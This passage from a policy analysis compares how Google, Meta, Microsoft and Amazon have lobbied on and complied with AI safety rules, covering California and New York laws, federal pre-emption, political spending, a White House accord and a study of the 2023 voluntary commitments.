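American state laws are a useful comparison because companies cannot opt out of them and can only try to influence them. Their lobbying shows what they would prefer.

Google and Meta, which later made opposite choices about the EU code, both opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google predicted that the state would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (Local News Matters, 2024). The Markup (2024) described the tech giants as vocal opponents and noted that Microsoft had also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

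Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports overlap with the code's safety chapter.

None of the four companies campaigned for the bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Google left the opposition to TechNet, a trade group that represents it. CCIA, which had criticised the EU code, and TechNet said they would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Gizmodo reported that two other groups with members such as Amazon, Google and Meta also opposed it.

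After Newsom signed, however, a Meta spokesperson told KQED (*Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*) that the company supported "balanced AI regulation" and that the law was "a positive step in that direction". Only ten weeks after refusing to sign the EU code, Meta publicly spoke more favorably of this safety law than Google did.

The statement is only weak evidence against the view that Meta rejects all outside safety rules. Meta made it once the law was certain, when opposition would have achieved nothing. The law is also less strict than the European rules. It does not require outside evaluation, and the committee's analysis lists a cut in its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, whereas Meta's maximum fine under the AI Act is about $6 billion.

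New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, regulates the same kind of company. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Meta had opposed it through the groups Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA. It described Google's opposition more loosely, as coming from an industry group with ties to the company.

This makes Meta look more hostile than the evidence justifies. Google and Amazon are also members of CCIA, so its lobbying counts against them as much as against Meta. The lobbying is also weak evidence of any one member's views, because a trade group can take a position that some members do not share. The Institute did not assess Microsoft or Amazon, and neither appears to have taken a prominent public position of its own on SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

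### Attempts to override state laws

Meta and Google have also supported pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta advocated it in 2025 and warned that differing state laws would be hard to comply with. Google called for federal leadership that year and argued that state rules could hinder innovation. In June 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) named Google among the companies lobbying Congress to pre-empt state rules. Google executives or lobbyists had met a dozen congressional aides during the aides' trip to Austin.

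Whether a company's support for pre-emption shows opposition to safety rules depends on what would replace the state laws. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's SB 53 while saying it would prefer a federal framework.

Some proposals would have replaced state AI laws with very little. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

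The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would let states keep stricter laws. A company that wanted one strong national standard could have supported the original bill, while one that mainly wanted fewer rules would have preferred the moratorium.

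In July, Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organisations. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA was not among them. CCIA has argued for pre-emption mainly on economic grounds. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, based on its own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

Google and Meta are hard to tell apart on this issue. If Google's attitude to outside rules differed from Meta's as much as their decisions on the EU code suggest, Google would probably have defended at least some state safety laws, but there is no sign that it has.

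### Political spending

Meta stands out for its election spending. It gave $65 million to four super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, cited a *New York Times* report that the committees supported candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI laws or a halt to new data centres. Two of the committees returned $25 million in July and August 2026, and a spokesperson attributed the refunds to "adjustments".

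The remaining $40 million is tiny beside Meta's annual revenue but large in state politics. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are not known to have funded super PACs of their own on this scale.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described two larger rival networks linked to AI companies other than Meta. OpenAI's president and investors funded Leading the Future, and Anthropic's chief executive was among the donors to Public First, which favours tighter regulation. Together the networks spent $21.3 million for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature.

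OpenAI signed the whole EU code, so a company's signature does not show what its leaders will do about regulation elsewhere. Meta's spending is still the best evidence outside Europe that it works harder than the other three to influence who writes the rules, though some of the money may have been meant to influence policy on data centres rather than safety.

### An accord that Meta helped to write

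On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, where several of them signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had refused to sign the EU code, proposed the accord and circulated a draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, which had also signed the EU code. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the code but did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch.

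The accord asks AI developers to adopt four practices, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, set out:

- internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and can block cyberattacks;
- a dedicated team to run those controls;
- an external auditor to check that they work;
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

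All four have counterparts in the code's safety chapter. Zuckerberg was willing to recommend an outside auditor and a board committee, so Meta is very unlikely to have refused the code because it found such measures unacceptable in themselves. The accord and the code differ in who controls the measures. Under the accord, a company appoints its own auditor, industry representatives meet to develop the standards, and there are no penalties or deadlines. Under the code, officials receive the reports and can ask why a company did not follow the rules.

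Zuckerberg's role has other possible explanations. He had grown close to Trump, and a voluntary accord could help prevent a stricter law. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Microsoft and Amazon have not publicly explained why they did not sign the accord, and their absence does not show that they oppose safety rules. Microsoft had agreed to more demanding scrutiny a few months earlier. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies would give the Commerce Department early versions of their models to evaluate before release. That arrangement is also voluntary, and outsiders know little about its terms. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the administration reviewed a testing framework with Microsoft and other companies but did not publish it.

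### How well signatures predict conduct

An earlier set of promises gives some evidence of whether companies honor what they sign. In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among seven companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including on adversarial testing, security and public reporting. Nine more companies joined later.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external testers. A company scored a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it met an indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

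The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, with 83%, and Apple the lowest, with 13%. All four companies discussed here were above average:

| Company | Score | Indicators met, of 30 | Security of model parameters, of 3 | All other indicators, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 76.7% | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

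The last two columns, calculated from the published results, show how much the scores depend on three indicators about protecting a model's parameters from theft. Meta scored zero on these, but it published the parameters of its main model, so it had much less to protect. Without these three indicators, Meta ties with Microsoft and is one point ahead of Amazon.

Every company in the study had signed the same text, but their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. Signing was therefore a poor guide to how much a company would do, or at least to how much it would show it had done. The study included no companies that had refused to sign, so it cannot show whether signing made any difference.

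Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with government. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had all promised to share information, but at the end of 2024 there was no public evidence that any of them had done so in the way the researchers required. By signing the EU code, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have since agreed to report to the AI Office, which is one of the main commitments that Meta has not accepted.

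The scores may also miss promises that a company keeps without publishing proof, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Conversely, and just as seriously, public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable test results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier AI Auditing* and argue that only independent auditors with access to confidential material can establish whether a company's safety claims are true.

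The White House had no means of checking whether companies kept their 2023 commitments. The AI Office can demand documents from signatories of the EU code and fine a company for misleading answers, so signing the code may predict conduct better than signing the 2023 commitments did. If so, much of the reason will be the law, which gives the office the same powers over Meta even though it did not sign.

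### The reading that best fits each company

Google tends to oppose rules while they are being drafted and accept them once they are unavoidable. It opposed SB 1047, criticized the draft code and lobbied against state laws, then signed every chapter of the code even though it had more models to bring into compliance than Microsoft or Amazon. It was slow to publish its training-data summaries. The evidence for this pattern is fairly strong because it comes from Google's own statements and actions over several years. It suggests that Google will comply with binding rules, though it doesn't show that Google wants them.

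Microsoft prefers to work with regulators and influence the details. It sent the drafters replacement wording, joined the Signatory Taskforce, added the code's risks to its safety framework and agreed to testing by the US government. It has good business reasons to cooperate, and it had few large models of its own when it signed. The evidence for a cooperative attitude is moderately strong, but there is much less evidence of how Microsoft would react to a safety rule that delayed an important product.

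Almost any reading of Amazon's choice is tentative. The company signed without explaining why, and most of what is known about its views on safety laws comes from trade groups that also represent its competitors. Its conduct is consistent with doing what business customers expect of a supplier, but several other explanations fit equally well.

Meta is willing to make safety commitments, but it resists rules when an outside authority decides what they mean and whether the company has followed them. This explains why it published a safety framework and promoted the White House accord, yet refused to sign the Code's safety chapter, which it could have signed without the others. Its campaign spending and support for pre-emption are consistent with this resistance.

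The main alternative explanation is that Meta objects specifically to EU regulation. It had declined to join even the EU's much less demanding AI Pact, but called California's law a positive step. Meta also opposed two other US state measures, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. It is therefore fairly certain that Meta resists the EU's safety rules more than the other three companies do, but only probable that it would resist any regulator with similar powers.
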